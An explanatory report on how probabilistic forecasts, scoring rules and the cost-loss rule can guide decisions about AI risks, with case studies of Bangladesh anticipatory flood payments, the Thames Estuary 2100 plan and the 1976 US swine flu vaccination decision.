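# Using forecasts to identify and mitigate AI risks: methods and limits

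## What a forecast is and how it can guide a decision

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen or how likely it is. Meteorologists, epidemiologists and safety engineers forecast floods, outbreaks and reactor accidents so that others can prepare for them. More recently, governments, research institutes and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have turned to forecasts of AI risks. These are harms that AI systems could cause or make worse, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or the loss of human control over the systems. Many of these harms have rarely or never happened on a large scale, so people deciding on safeguards must rely on judgment about what is likely. A forecast states that judgment in a form that others can compare with other forecasts and later check against what happens.

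A probabilistic forecast states the probability of an outcome that the forecaster defines in advance, or gives a range of possible values for it with a probability for each. Words are a poor substitute for these numbers because readers may not interpret them as the writer intended. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts how President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff in 1961 to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs thought the chance of success was roughly 30%, but their report said the plan had a "fair chance". The writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took the phrase more favourably, and he approved the invasion, which failed.

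The Bay of Pigs invasion happened only once, so the 30% could not be a frequency. When events repeat, an assessor can estimate a frequency from a sample. For example, a sample of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses gives an estimate of how often the system errs. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that when uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, risk scientists often use subjective probabilities, which express how uncertain an assessor is given the evidence. Most forecasts of AI risk are subjective in this sense. A single forecast of 30% can hardly be called right or wrong, because it allows for either outcome, so checking a forecaster requires many forecasts.

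### Settling and scoring forecasts

Resolving a forecasting question means settling it once the outcome is known. A question that resolves cleanly names an event and a date. *Compromising improves forecasting* gives examples from a 2011 tournament: whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012, and whether a foreign force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012. Looser wording leads to disputes. In 2023, analysts were still debating whether uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023).

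The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Take an invented forecaster who answers three questions about the coming year:

| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
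|---|---|---|---|
| Will a certain company release a new AI model by 30 June? | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Will a national agency report an AI-assisted attack on a power grid by 31 December? | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will a certain AI safety bill become law by 31 December? | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 |

The three squares add up to 0.74, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.247. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. One bad miss almost cancelled the benefit of two good answers, so three questions are too few to judge a forecaster.

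Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to state the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability p but states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is smallest when q equals p, so she cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fools only himself.

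Brier also compared forecasters with a baseline forecast, a simple rule that they should beat. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the forecaster scored 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because he counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.) A score is hard to interpret without the baseline's score on the same questions.

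Calibration is a narrower quality. It is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 predictions at five probability levels. Two of the eight events rated impossible happened, as did nine of the twelve rated at 75%, exactly the predicted share. This comparison shows where a forecaster goes wrong, but good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In Kolassa's data, 30 of the 64 events occurred, so a person who answered 47% to everything would have been almost perfectly calibrated without showing which events to prepare for. That person's Brier score would have been 0.249, worse than the 0.199 for the forecasts in the example.

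Feedback matters a good deal for calibration. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within days and are particularly well calibrated, as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes. People who forecast rare disasters may wait decades for a single outcome.

### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases from which they take a starting probability, and then adjust for the details of the case at hand. They must choose which class to use. For the Kabila question, a forecaster could count how often sitting presidents lose office in any period of a few months, or how often they lose it around an election, and the two rates may differ widely. Training materials for the 2011 tournament told people to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the event. For some questions,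 every available reference class is poor. The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent for Russian threats of nuclear use in Ukraine, but a frequency cannot be estimated from one case that happened sixty years ago in different circumstances. Forecasting new AI capabilities involves the same problem.

When there is too little data, analysts may use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates. Organisers typically define each quantity precisely, ask the experts for private estimates with ranges, let them compare reasons and revise, and then combine the results. Some organisers also ask the experts test questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give each expert's ranges.

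The simplest ways to combine estimates are to take the mean or the median, which is the middle value when the estimates are put in order. Both cancel some of the random error in individual judgments, but they can give very different results. Suppose five experts put the chance of some accident at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 60%. The median is 4%, while the mean is 15.4%, mostly because of one expert. The median limits the effect of a careless or eccentric answer, but it also ignores how alarmed that expert was. Neither method adds knowledge that the panel lacks, and if all five experts have read the same mistaken article, neither will remove the resulting error.

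Some people forecast consistently better than others. From 2011 to 2015 the research arm of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments among five university groups. The Good Judgment Project won in all four years, collecting over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. Each year it moved the most accurate 2% of volunteers into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average.

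That record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved soon enough for a yearly ranking. The skill may not carry over to AI, and for the largest questions nobody can check yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no one has a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level), because it has not arrived. Language models drafted most of this report, which was published by RAND, a US policy research organisation, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

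### Five uses of a forecast in risk work

Safety engineers commonly describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood, and the severity of its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to AI. Forecasts can supply the likelihood and often the severity. People who manage risks can use forecasts to find risks, rank them, judge how soon they will arrive, choose between safeguards, and trigger action.

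Forecasts help least directly with finding risks, because nobody can give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. People discover risks while building a scenario, when they set out each step from the source of danger to the harm. However, asking for a probability at every step reveals steps that no one has examined, and a step on which informed people differ by 40 percentage points is worth examining more closely.

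To rank threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks, the British government's National Risk Register places them on a single grid of likelihood and impact. Published AI risk estimates often don't provide enough information to do this. According to Touzet and colleagues, most of them measure what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show who would use the model, against which targets, or how much damage would result. Ranking risks by test scores alone could easily put the wrong one first.

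A planner deciding when to start building a safeguard needs the event's probability by each of several dates, because a single "most likely year" doesn't show the risk of finishing too late. Suppose forecasters give an event a 10% chance of happening within two years and a 50% chance within ten. If the safeguard takes two years to build and work starts today, there is a 10% chance that the event happens before the safeguard is ready, and each month of delay raises that chance.

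Defenders need a breakdown of the risk to choose between safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates, for nine attack scenarios, how much of the added risk comes from a higher chance of success and how much from greater damage when an attack succeeds. Defenders with a limited budget would spend more on access controls if most of the added risk came from a higher chance of success, and more on backups if it came from greater damage.

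A trigger is a forecast value or measurement, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action. So far, AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for governments as well. For example, governments would rethink plans that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. Agreeing on the trigger early makes it harder for people to redefine danger when acting becomes burdensome. A measured trigger is harder to dispute than a forecast, but the dangerous ability may already exist by the time the trigger is reached. Using a forecast can give people more time to act, but it risks a false alarm, in which they act on a forecast of an event that then does not happen.

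### The cost-loss rule

How high must a probability be before action is worth its price? Meteorologists answer with a simple model whose history Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. Suppose a safeguard costs C and fully prevents a loss L, and let p be the probability of the harmful event. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not act pays L if the event comes and nothing if it does not, which over many such decisions averages pL. Acting is the cheaper course when C < pL, or

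p > C/L.

Few safeguards work completely. If this one removes only a fraction e of the loss, the person who acts pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L < pL. The terms in pL without e cancel, leaving C < peL, or

p > C/(eL).

The same forecast can justify buying an effective safeguard but not a less effective one at the same cost. Suppose a safeguard costs C = 1 and the possible loss is L = 20, in the same unit. A perfect safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 5%, while one that removes half the loss (e = 0.5) is worth buying only above 10%. At a forecast of 8%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 1.6. Buying the perfect safeguard lowers that to 1, but buying the half-effective one raises it to 1.8, because an expected loss of 0.8 remains.

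Thresholds can be very low in practice. Richardson lists estimates of C/L of 0.03 for farmers drying raisins and 0.125 for highway authorities gritting roads in winter. A forecaster should therefore report the probability and let the user decide whether to act, because a 5% probability is high enough for the farmer to act on but too low for the highway authority.

A low threshold also produces many false alarms, even when everyone behaves sensibly. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep, worth $600 in total, so the boy should shout at any probability above 10%. Up to nine alarms in ten could then be false, and real villagers would stop coming. If their willingness to respond rises in direct proportion to the boy's threshold, and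 responding costs little, the best threshold rises to about 58%. That figure assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common, and there is less to gain from raising the threshold for rare events. False alarms are still a problem for anyone who intends to trigger costly action repeatedly on small probabilities.

The rule rests on assumptions that are much harder to meet for AI than for raisins. The user has to know C, L and e. For a delay to a new AI model, C would include the benefits that patients or firms forgo, and estimates of those benefits will differ. The loss must also be measured on the same scale as the cost. Richardson shows that this scale need not be money, since a user can rank outcomes by preference instead, and that a person who especially dreads the loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. But if the loss is a catastrophe a million times larger than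 the cost, the threshold falls to one in a million, and no forecaster has a track record that could be used to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

The rule's main limitation is that it assumes the probability is accurate. A user can correct for a forecaster's known bias, but not if the forecaster has no track record. In that case, it helps to ask for a range. If the credible range is 8% to 20%, every value is above a threshold of 5%, and the user can act without settling the exact figure. A range of 1% to 20% doesn't settle whether to act. Neither does the panel of five experts above, whose median of 4% is below the threshold and whose mean of 15.4% is well above it. A decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean. One who suspects that the 60% estimate was a mistake has reason to prefer the median.

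A forecasting error can change a decision while barely affecting the overall accuracy score. Forecasting 1% for events that happen 3% of the time adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but it reverses the decision of anyone whose threshold is 2%. Forecasts with unimpressive scores can also be useful. Richardson examined forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time. By the Brier score, the forecasts were only 6% better than the baseline, but users with very low cost-loss ratios obtained up to about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

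### Conditional forecasts and causes

Forecasts often fail to influence decisions because they do not show what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if another event happens. For example, a pair of conditional forecasts could compare the chance of a serious AI accident if a safety law passes with the chance if it does not.

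The difference between the two can be far from the actual effect of the law. For example, the law might have no effect in any of 1,000 possible futures. In half of them, AI developers are already cautious, so they have few accidents and do not lobby against the law. In the other half, they are careless and fight it.

| Developers | Law passes | Accidents | Law fails | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
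| Cautious (500 futures) | 400 | 8 (2%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Careless (500 futures) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at 3.6% if the law passes and 8.4% if it fails, even though the law has no effect on the risk. The numbers differ because the law is more likely to pass when developers are cautious.

Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A when one observes B, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A when someone brings B about. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses this distinction to argue against proposals to let prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, choose policies. Treating the first probability as the second can make a policy look better or worse than it is. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes an opposition party that wins an election because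 the economy is already bad. The economy then stays bad, and the conditional forecast makes the party look harmful. Similarly, a frightening accident could both prompt a safety law and be a sign of more accidents to come, so a useful law would appear to raise the risk.

One remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the common cause as well. In the table, the risk is 2% in the cautious futures and 10% in the careless ones, with or without the law, so the law's apparent benefit disappears. This works only if the forecaster has thought of the right cause, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more circumstances are considered. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, though perhaps not for AI forecasters. Alexander knows of at least one company that attempts something similar, but of no study of how well it works. Deciding at random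 who gets the safeguard would remove its link with the common cause. This is feasible for a training course or a software filter, but hardly ever for a national law.

The same distinction applies to the fraction e in the cost-loss rule, because e is a causal effect, the share of the loss that the safeguard itself removes. An analyst who took e from the bottom row of the table would conclude that the law cuts the risk by 57%, when its true effect is zero.

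## Acting on flood forecasts in Bangladesh and on the Thames

River forecasters can check their predictions within days, but nobody can yet check a forecast of the sea level in 2100. Public bodies have acted on both kinds of forecast. In Bangladesh, the United Nations (UN) agreed in advance to send money to poor households as soon as a river forecast crossed a set level. On the Thames, British planners assumed that their sea-level forecasts would change, so they drew up several sequences of flood-defence works and a way of choosing between them later.

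### The Bangladesh scheme in July 2020

Humanitarian aid usually arrives after a disaster. In 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached flooded households in Bangladesh 100 days after the flood peak, as Pople, Hill and colleagues note in *The Importance of Being Early* (2026). Anticipatory action is meant to avoid this delay. Before the flood season, agencies agree on a forecast trigger, what each will do when a forecast reaches it, and who will pay.

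*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) is the UN's plan for floods on the Jamuna, the Bangladeshi stretch of the Brahmaputra. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million for it. The World Food Programme (WFP) would receive $4.25 million, mostly for cash payments. The rest would pay for animal feed and flood-proof storage from the Food and Agriculture Organization, and for health services and hygiene kits from the UN Population Fund.

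The scheme used two forecasts and had two stages. The first forecast came from the European Commission's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which feeds weather forecasts into a model of how water moves through a river basin to estimate the probability of different river flows. The readiness trigger was met if the forecast showed, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, which happens about once in five years. Meeting this trigger released money for preparations only.

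The second forecast came from Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. It gives a single water level for each of the next five days, without a probability. If it showed the river rising more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, agencies could spend the whole sum.

CERF's head approved the plan on 26 June 2020, and the GloFAS forecast reached the readiness trigger on 4 July. That day, the national five-day forecast showed the river falling (Hassan, 2021, *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*). The agencies had already agreed to act on the longer-range forecast, so they didn't have to argue about which was right. CERF confirmed the funding within four hours, and WFP staff started phoning households to check their details.

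On 11 July the national forecast showed the river crossing the activation level on 15 July. It crossed a day earlier, on 14 July, and peaked at the gauge on 16 July. WFP sent its first payments on 14 July, about two days before that peak and three days after the forecast. However, the flood reached many villages later than it reached the gauge, and households received their money an average of seven days before the local peak. WFP paid more than half of them on 14 July and the others on 15, 16, 18 and 30 July.

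Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for roughly two weeks' food. The plan was to pay 61,500 households, including 6,000 through the Red Crescent, but WFP paid only 23,434. Payment arrangements limited the scheme more than the forecast did. Covid-19 restrictions forced WFP to use old lists of beneficiaries. It aimed for 40,000 households on those lists and contacted 38,000, but paid only those with a working account at bKash, the one mobile-money company it had time to contract. Counting all forms of aid, the scheme reached 321,715 people instead of the planned 390,000, according to CERF's *Bangladesh Rapid Response*.

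### Choosing a trigger from past floods

The planners first had to decide which floods were bad enough to justify paying. Residents told surveyors that they leave home when water covers the floor, which happens at about one metre above the danger level. Records from the past 55 years suggested that the river reaches this height about once in ten years. The five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the trigger for payment 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres above the danger level. A lower trigger catches more of the floods that forecasters underestimate but produces more false alarms.

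They then replayed the past. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN office, examined both models against flood records since 1987, separately and together, and the partners revised the thresholds after discussing the results. Hassan lists the years in which the GloFAS flow reached the readiness level and those in which the river reached the activation level. Arranged as a table, with the monsoon seasons from 1987 to 2019 counted as 33, they look like this:

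| | River reached activation level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| GloFAS reached readiness level | 2 hits (1988, 2019) | 3 false alarms (1995, 2003, 2004) |
| GloFAS stayed below it | 3 misses (2013, 2016, 2017) | 25 other seasons |

Two of the five alarms GloFAS gave were followed by activation, or 40%. It also gave alarms for two of the five floods, again 40%. The two figures are equal only because GloFAS happened to miss as many floods as it gave false alarms. Planners need the first figure to estimate how often they will prepare unnecessarily, and the second to estimate how often a flood will come when they are unprepared.

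The share of seasons classified correctly would be a poor guide to the trigger's usefulness. The trigger was right in 27 of 33 seasons, but a rule of never preparing would have been right in 28.

Two out of five is also a small sample, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%, so the replay could not show with any confidence whether the readiness trigger was good or bad. As Hassan describes it, the replay also compared the flow in GloFAS with the recorded water level. This tests whether the two measures agree about which years were severe, which is easier than predicting the flow ten days ahead.

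Such a weak signal was still worth acting on because preparing costs little compared with paying, and the cost-loss rule justifies a cheaper action at a lower probability. The planners also limited the damage from a missed alarm. If the five-day forecast reached its trigger without an earlier alarm from GloFAS, CERF would still release the money. The agencies would lose preparation time but could still pay households.

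The activation forecast had a better record. At the Sariakandi gauge, further down the river, it had predicted 67% of floods five days ahead, and 29% of its alarms were false, or about 27 false alarms for every 100 floods. However, that test counted a flood whenever the river passed the ordinary danger level, which happens about every second year at Bahadurabad. The forecast may do better or worse on floods 0.85 metres higher, which are much rarer.

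Pople and colleagues describe the 2020 river forecasts as highly accurate. Hassan found them within 15 centimetres of the observed level up to three days ahead, but at four and five days they had the timing wrong and were some 30 to 40 centimetres too low. The July flood was large enough for the forecast to cross the trigger anyway. If a flood had peaked only 20 centimetres above the trigger, an error of that size might have delayed the alarm until the flood was three days away.

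Past floods are useful for setting a trigger only if the river keeps behaving as it did. Using records from 1964 to 2020, Hassan puts the once-in-ten-years level at 20.5 metres, but the records from 1991 onwards give 20.7 metres. The river exceeded the activation level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests that silting of the channel or climate change may be the cause. The planners wanted a trigger for exceptional floods, and one that goes off almost every year would exhaust the fund. But the river forecasts did not reach the thresholds again between 2020 and August 2023, when Scott published *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*, a review of the scheme.

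### What the early cash achieved

Pople and colleagues estimated the effect of the early cash by comparing 6,803 households that WFP selected for payment with 2,235 that it excluded. Both groups came from the same lists and areas, and most of the excluded households were left out because they had no working bKash account. Interviewers phoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. In a smaller survey after five months, they asked about hunger during the flood.

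| Outcome | Households without the cash | Difference among households selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any step to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the interview | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

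Most of these effects are modest, which is understandable because the payment covered two weeks' food in a flood that lasted more than a month. The largest effect is a 62% reduction in hunger, but that estimate relies on what 1,441 households remembered five months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) had reported a 36% reduction. By the fifth month, adults in the households that received money were still eating better, but children's meals and life satisfaction no longer differed between the two groups.

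WFP did not choose the households at random. People with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have differed in other ways that the survey did not measure. The results held when the economists looked only at households paid on 14 July, which had no time to reactivate an old account to qualify. The main welfare effects also persisted among people with no schooling.

A more important gap is that no group received the same money shortly after the flood. The study shows that households were better off with early cash than with none during the months before normal aid would have come, but not how much of the gain came from paying before the flood instead of soon after it. If prompt payment afterwards worked as well, agencies could wait until they knew who had been flooded and avoid false alarms. In an earlier abstract, Pople and colleagues claimed that paying one day earlier near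 the flood peak made households better off. The 2026 paper presents this result as exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Some evidence suggests that the timing mattered, since the paid households did more before the water came. They may have done so because they had money to spend or because they took the payment as a warning. Only 60% of the households that weren't paid reported receiving any early warning. If the warning explains most of the difference, a text message might achieve much of the effect at far lower cost.

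Cash also makes false alarms less wasteful. A poor family can use the money even if the river stays low, whereas an unnecessary evacuation leaves people worse off. The net cost of a false alarm is therefore less than the sum paid out, so agencies can reasonably accept more false alarms than they could for a safeguard that is useless without a flood.

### Floods outside the scheme

In June 2022, flash floods in the north-east affected 7.2 million people, and no agency had an anticipatory scheme ready there. The existing schemes covered slower river floods in other districts, such as those along the Jamuna. Sheikh explains in *Flash floods in Bangladesh* that forecasters had predicted the rain three days ahead, but the water ran off steep hills so quickly that the flood surprised residents. CERF sent money afterwards through its ordinary emergency grants.

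In July 2024, WFP paid households in five northern districts four days before the flood. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Bangladesh, July 2024* (2024) describes this as the largest anticipatory operation so far for a fast-onset hazard. In August, rain flooded the east of the country. *Bangladesh Flooding* (2024), a briefing by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, reports that people considered it the worst flooding in three decades. The IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, counts 5.1 million people affected in the north that year, 3.7 million in the north-east and 5.8 million in the south-east. Almost two-thirds of them were therefore outside the region where the Jamuna scheme operated. A replay of past floods at Bahadurabad would not have counted the floods in the east as misses, because it measures only what happens at that gauge.

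There is much less evidence on false alarms. Floods followed the activations of July 2020 and July 2024. But if 29% of alarms were false, two alarms would both be correct about half the time, so these successes hardly narrow down the true false-alarm rate.

Agencies have since asked for more time to prepare, and the readiness trigger now works 15 days ahead, according to CERF (2023). Forecasts are usually less accurate further ahead. In the 2020 plan, the fit between GloFAS forecasts and observed flow (R², where 1 is perfect) is 0.76 at ten days and 0.61 at fifteen, based on only one year of data. Scott found that many people involved would accept less reliable forecasts in order to act earlier, although donors might not. Officials also wanted more freedom to move money to unexpected floods. The UN's senior official in Bangladesh can already halt a payment after the trigger is reached. More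 discretion could help with floods like those of 2022, but it could also bring back the delays the trigger was introduced to prevent.

Anticipatory schemes have nevertheless spread. WFP activated one ahead of flash floods in Teknaf, in the far south-east, in May 2025. UN Bangladesh (2026) counts 26 active schemes for floods, cyclones, landslides, heatwaves and cold waves, with more than $20 million set aside.

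### Planning the Thames defences to 2100

London's defences against high tides include the Thames Barrier, in use since 1982, and long stretches of wall and embankment. Replacing the Barrier would take decades of planning and construction, so the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, could not wait until the sea was dangerously high to start. It also could not use past forecasts as a test, because no one has forecast a century of sea-level rise and then seen the result.

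The agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, put the likely rise in sea level by the end of the century at 20 to 90 centimetres. The planners designed the main programme for 90 centimetres and checked whether it could also cope with an unlikely extreme, in which melting polar ice and larger storm surges would raise the highest water levels by 2.7 metres. The worst case had been 4.2 metres earlier in the project, before climate scientists lowered it. If engineers had committed to that earlier figure, they would have prepared for 1.5 metres more than the revised worst case.

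The planners worked out how much extra water each kind of defence could handle and in what order the works could be built, rather than choosing one figure and building for it. The first steps are to maintain and raise the existing walls. Engineers can also modify the Barrier's gates to hold back higher tides. If the sea rises faster, the options include flood storage areas, a new barrier further downstream or, at the extreme, a permanent barrage with locks for ships. The plan asks local authorities to keep land free for the later works. This limits what people can build there now, but otherwise the best site for a new barrier might already be occupied when a future government needs it.

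The agency monitors ten indicators, including the average sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the walls and the number of times the Barrier closes, to judge when to bring forward or postpone a decision. A calculation with invented numbers shows how a decision point allows for building time. Suppose the existing defences are adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and a new barrier takes 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 20 centimetres during those 25 years, so the government must decide by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres, 50 years after the start. If the sea rises 16 millimetres a year, it will rise 40 centimetres while the barrier is planned and built, so the government must decide by the time the rise reaches 20 centimetres, after only about 12 years.

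This method still relies on a forecast, but only for the 25 years of construction rather than the whole century. It can fail if the sea starts rising faster after the decision. Suppose a government decides to build when the sea has risen 40 centimetres, expecting a further 8 millimetres a year. If the rate increases to 12 millimetres, the sea will have risen 70 centimetres by the time the barrier opens, instead of the expected 60. The government can guard against this by deciding earlier, but it then risks building too soon.

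The indicators can also mislead. The agency wants to limit closures of the Thames Barrier to about 50 a year, to keep it reliable and leave time for maintenance. Operators closed it 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but 41 of those closures were mainly a response to heavy river flow after exceptional rain. A planner who looked only at the count might have concluded that the sea had risen much faster than expected. One wet winter is weak evidence of the trend, so planners need several years of data and the reason for each closure.

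The agency updated the plan in 2023, after a ten-year review. London now has to raise the defences upstream of the Barrier by 2050, fifteen years earlier than in the original plan. Higher walls there let operators close the Barrier on fewer high tides. The update also calls for a decision by 2040, rather than around 2050, on whether to upgrade or replace the Barrier, so that the new works can be ready by 2070. The planners could change these dates without abandoning works already built, which is the main advantage of planning in stages. The plan's hardest test will come when a government has to pay for a very expensive barrier decades before anyone can be sure that London needs it.

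### What each design requires

The Bangladesh design needs many past events of the same kind, measured in the same place, so that planners can count hits, misses and false alarms. Even in 33 seasons, one river had only five floods at the activation level. The design also needs an action that people can complete within days and that does little harm if the forecast is wrong.

The Thames design can work without a record of accurate forecasts, but the danger must grow slowly and measurably, and the warning must come early enough to finish the works. AI developers' capability thresholds depend on the same conditions. The planners must also know roughly how much each defence can withstand to work back from the danger to a decision date.

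Neither design suited the flash floods in north-eastern Bangladesh in June 2022. Forecasters had no tested threshold for them, and the water rose too quickly for anyone to build or deliver much once the danger was visible. For such places, Sheikh suggests community warning systems that would give people time to leave, even if they could not save their crops and animals.

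## Epidemic forecasts: swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19

The flood planners in Bangladesh could test their trigger against 33 monsoon seasons. In 1976, American health officials had to judge whether a new strain of influenza would cause a pandemic, and scientists had good records of only three earlier pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. During Covid-19, forecasters had far more data and could check each prediction within weeks, but their forecasts of new cases were least reliable when cases were rising or falling quickly.

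### What officials knew after Fort Dix

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, developed respiratory infections, and one died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the dead man. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, this caused alarm because the men seemed to have caught the virus from one another rather than from pigs. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it, and its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, a change that experts expected to lead to a pandemic. Scientists also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

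By March, investigators had found 13 cases of illness at the camp. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200. The camp held 19,000 people, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006), so the virus had reached between 1% and 3% of them. Searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread between people. This was reassuring but not conclusive, because the flu season was ending and, in 1918, several months had passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the main epidemic.

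Experts also relied on a weak reference class. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that worldwide epidemics had come every 11 years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another was due soon. Three dates give only two intervals, and the 28 years between 1918 and 1946 do not fit the pattern. A member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee argued that a pandemic had followed every time scientists found a new strain. But scientists could easily have missed strains that infected a few hundred people and died out, and counting those strains would have lowered the estimated chance of a pandemic.

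### From private odds to a certainty

The advisory committee met on 10 March. Nobody at the meeting gave a number for the chance of a pandemic, but most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put it between 2% and 20%. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely.

The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo calling widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and recommending vaccination for the whole country. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". Mathews reasoned that the probability must be above zero, and that no government could later tell voters it had ignored such a risk. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

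Within five days, Mathews was presenting a chance of perhaps one in ten as a certainty. He had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some committee members may have put the chance of each as low as 2%. On those figures, the chance of another 1918 pandemic was 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500.

President Gerald Ford also asked for a probability. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official under Mathews, refused to give him one, although he once offered "one to 99". In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg report that Cooper and Sencer were proud of refusing. Many doctors considered it unprofessional to put a number on a judgment that they could not support with laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen. But if the experts had given numbers,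 they would have seen how far they disagreed, and Ford would have had a reason to reconsider as the months passed without new cases. A fall from 10% to 1% is hard to miss, but the word "possible" was still accurate in July and so didn't show that the risk had fallen since March.

### The vaccination programme

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for several months. Sencer's memo therefore gave the government about two weeks to decide. It put making the vaccine, planning its distribution and vaccinating everyone into a single proposal. On 24 March, Ford asked a group of scientists for objections, heard none and announced the programme that afternoon. Congress provided $135 million.

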